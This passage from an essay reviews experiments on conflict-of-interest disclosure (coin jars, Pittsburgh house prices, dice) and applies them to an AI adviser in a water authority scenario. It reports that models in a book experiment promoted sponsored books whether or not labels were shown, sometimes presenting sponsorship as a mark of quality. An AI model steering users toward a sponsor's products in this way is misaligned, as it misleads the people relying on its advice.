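Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount the advice, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. A later study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both explanations. Its participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

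The coin experiment has two weaknesses. Nearly everybody underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and the fall in the estimators' earnings was only marginally significant. A second experiment, with 261 people estimating the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, avoided the first problem because the advisers were better at the task. The average suggestion was about $204,000 when interests were aligned, $236,000 when a conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was declared. *The Limits of Transparency*, a review by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), reports that the estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

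Only part of this carries over to an AI adviser. In the book experiment, the models promoted sponsored books in nearly the same way with or without labels, though they occasionally presented the sponsorship as a mark of quality. They showed no sign of exaggerating to make up for the label. Moral licensing depends on guilt, which a model may not feel, though the vendor's staff who write its instructions may. The readers did make the same mistake as the estimators, discounting the advice too little.

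Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, an adviser recommended one of two dice to roll for prizes. Some advisers gained only if the other person picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended that die, 52% of people took the advice if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% took it if the adviser disclosed the conflict. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but it also made refusing more awkward, because a refusal would suggest that they thought the adviser corrupt. The director is unlikely to worry about offending software, but she might worry about offending the vendor's account manager.

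Researchers disagree about how general these effects are. Some laboratory studies find that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those studies often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. According to Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, concern for reputation does not necessarily prevent the harm, although they suggest that competition between advisers may make disclosure unnecessary. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review, a second opinion helped, but apparently only when both advisers' interests were known, the biased advice was clearly biased, and the two opinions arrived together.

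In the dice experiments, people were less likely to take the bad advice when an outside source told them privately about the adviser's conflict of interest, when they decided out of the adviser's sight, or when they had time to think before choosing. The water authority's auditor, not the adviser, could privately tell the director what the vendor would gain from the closure, and she could decide during the 90-day wait without the adviser open on her screen.
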